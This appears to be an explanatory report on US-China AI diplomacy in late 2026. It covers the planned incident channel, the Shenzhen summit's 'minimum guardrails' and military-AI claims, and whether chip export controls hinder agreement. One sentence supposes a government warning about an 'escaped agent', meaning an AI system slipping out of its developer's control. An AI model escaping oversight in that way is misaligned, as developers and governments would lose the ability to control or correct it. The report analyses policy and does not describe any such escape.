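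Much about the channel is still undecided. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to say. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they have to use such a channel in an emergency.

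A warning channel also depends on national rules. The US government can warn China about an escaped agent only if the company tells the government first, and no federal law requires that. California's law requires a report, but it goes to the state. Whoever receives the warning must also decide whether to believe it, because a government behind a deliberate cyberattack would have good reason to call it an accident.

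A week after the summit, Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Bessent continued to prepare the talks. On 10 November he said they would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*).

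### The Shenzhen meeting and the official texts

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and lasted about an hour, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. Euronews reported this contrast under the headline *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

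Other headlines announced an agreement on "minimum guardrails". The phrase comes from an NBC interview quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that they "didn't get into the definition". This is at most a shared opinion, because two governments cannot carry out a measure that neither has described.

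China's official account does not mention guardrails. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His 2023 initiative contains nearly the same words. The account attributes this proposal to Xi alone, but it says both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, so Xinhua was willing to report an agreement where it thought there was one.

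The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reproduces his remarks, which differ in scope. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved.

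The first version would cover even a single drone choosing a single target, so it would restrict weapons that both countries are developing. The last would allow that drone to act alone as long as a general had ordered the offensive. This would change little, because armies are unlikely to let a machine launch a major operation anyway. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

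| Reported agreement | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (September) | White House fact sheet; next exchange "by November 2026" | State Council text; next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | White House fact sheet | State Council text |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" (September) | White House says both sides agreed | Official text says "AI" throughout the passage on the dialogue |
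| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump, in a television interview | Not in the official account |
| People involved in major military decisions (November) | Bessent, in a television interview | Only Xi's general remark about human control |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two September texts, which match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also confirms the dialogue and the channel. Both are therefore firm political commitments, although nobody has built the channel yet. The November claims rest on what two American officials told television interviewers. They may be true, since governments do not publish everything their leaders say, but a later Chinese government could deny them without contradicting anything China had published.

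Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A tariff truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027, so they will have to divide their time between AI and trade.

### New restrictions in the week of the summit

On 16 November, the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The 2022 and 2023 rules had not covered this rented access.

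A day earlier, news had come that the United States and eight partners had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, citing the Financial Times). As with the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023, American diplomats were working with allies on who gets the hardware. The United States has been much more willing to do this than to agree with the same allies on what developers must test.

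### Do chip controls rule out an agreement?

Critics of the controls argue that China cannot accept limits on frontier training while the United States denies it chips, because a limit agreed now would lock in the American lead. Defenders answer that the controls give Washington something to bargain with, or at least slow China down while others work on safety. Past dealings between the two governments offer a limited test of these claims.

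| US tightening | What happened next |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first controls | Biden and Xi met in Bali five weeks later; China complained to the WTO in December |
| October 2023: wider definition of advanced chips | China announced controls on graphite exports three days later, came to Bletchley Park within two weeks and agreed to AI talks within five |
| December 2024: memory chips and 140 more companies | China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
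| April 2025: licences for the H20 | Trump relented in July, after a deal in which China eased exports of rare-earth magnets |
| September 2025: subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | China announced sweeping controls on rare earths in October; both sides then suspended their measures for a year |
| November 2026: rented computing power | Trump and Xi met three days later, and Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety |

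The table is evidence against the claim that chip controls make agreement impossible. China agreed to its first AI talks with the United States less than a month after Washington tightened the controls in 2023, and the latest round of controls did not stop Xi from meeting Trump or asking for cooperation. Bessent similarly says that keeping people involved in military operations has nothing to do with competition.

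A milder version of the criticism still holds, which is that the chip controls may be one reason neither government has accepted a limit on its own developers. The two have agreed only on steps that demand little of them: meetings, a telephone line and a sentence about nuclear weapons. But Trump has his own reasons for rejecting limits. "Whoever wins with AI wins", he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in the same article, thinks strong joint action is very difficult because both countries have faith in AI as a means of competing. Repealing every US chip rule would not remove that faith.

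The case for leverage looks weak so far, mostly because Washington has not tried to use leverage for safety. In the two-country example, losing access to chips was the penalty for breaking an agreement. The United States imposed that penalty before there was an agreement to break, so it can now only offer relief. Trump has done so twice, without requiring Chinese companies to test anything in return. In 2025 he let Nvidia sell the H20 again as part of the bargain over magnets. That December he agreed to sales of the much better H200, which scores more than three times the limit BIS set in 2022, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

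The offer may also be losing its value, because China has less to gain from a licence if it does not want to buy the chips. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. China also found in 2025 that it had leverage, since American factories could not easily do without its rare earths.

The argument about time has better evidence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Yet DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 H800s, chips that the first rule had allowed, and Chinese companies narrowed the American lead in notable models between 2023 and 2025. Chinese developers might have caught up faster without the controls, but there is no way to test this.

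The time gained through export controls improves safety only if someone uses it. In the four years since the first controls, the United States adopted a reporting requirement for large training runs and then revoked it, and no government has installed the monitoring hardware that a verified agreement would need. The controls may also make such an agreement harder to verify. Most verification plans rely on chip records, which are easiest to keep while a few American and allied companies make nearly all advanced chips. If the controls lead China to make more of its own chips, foreign inspectors would have to find those chips without sales records.
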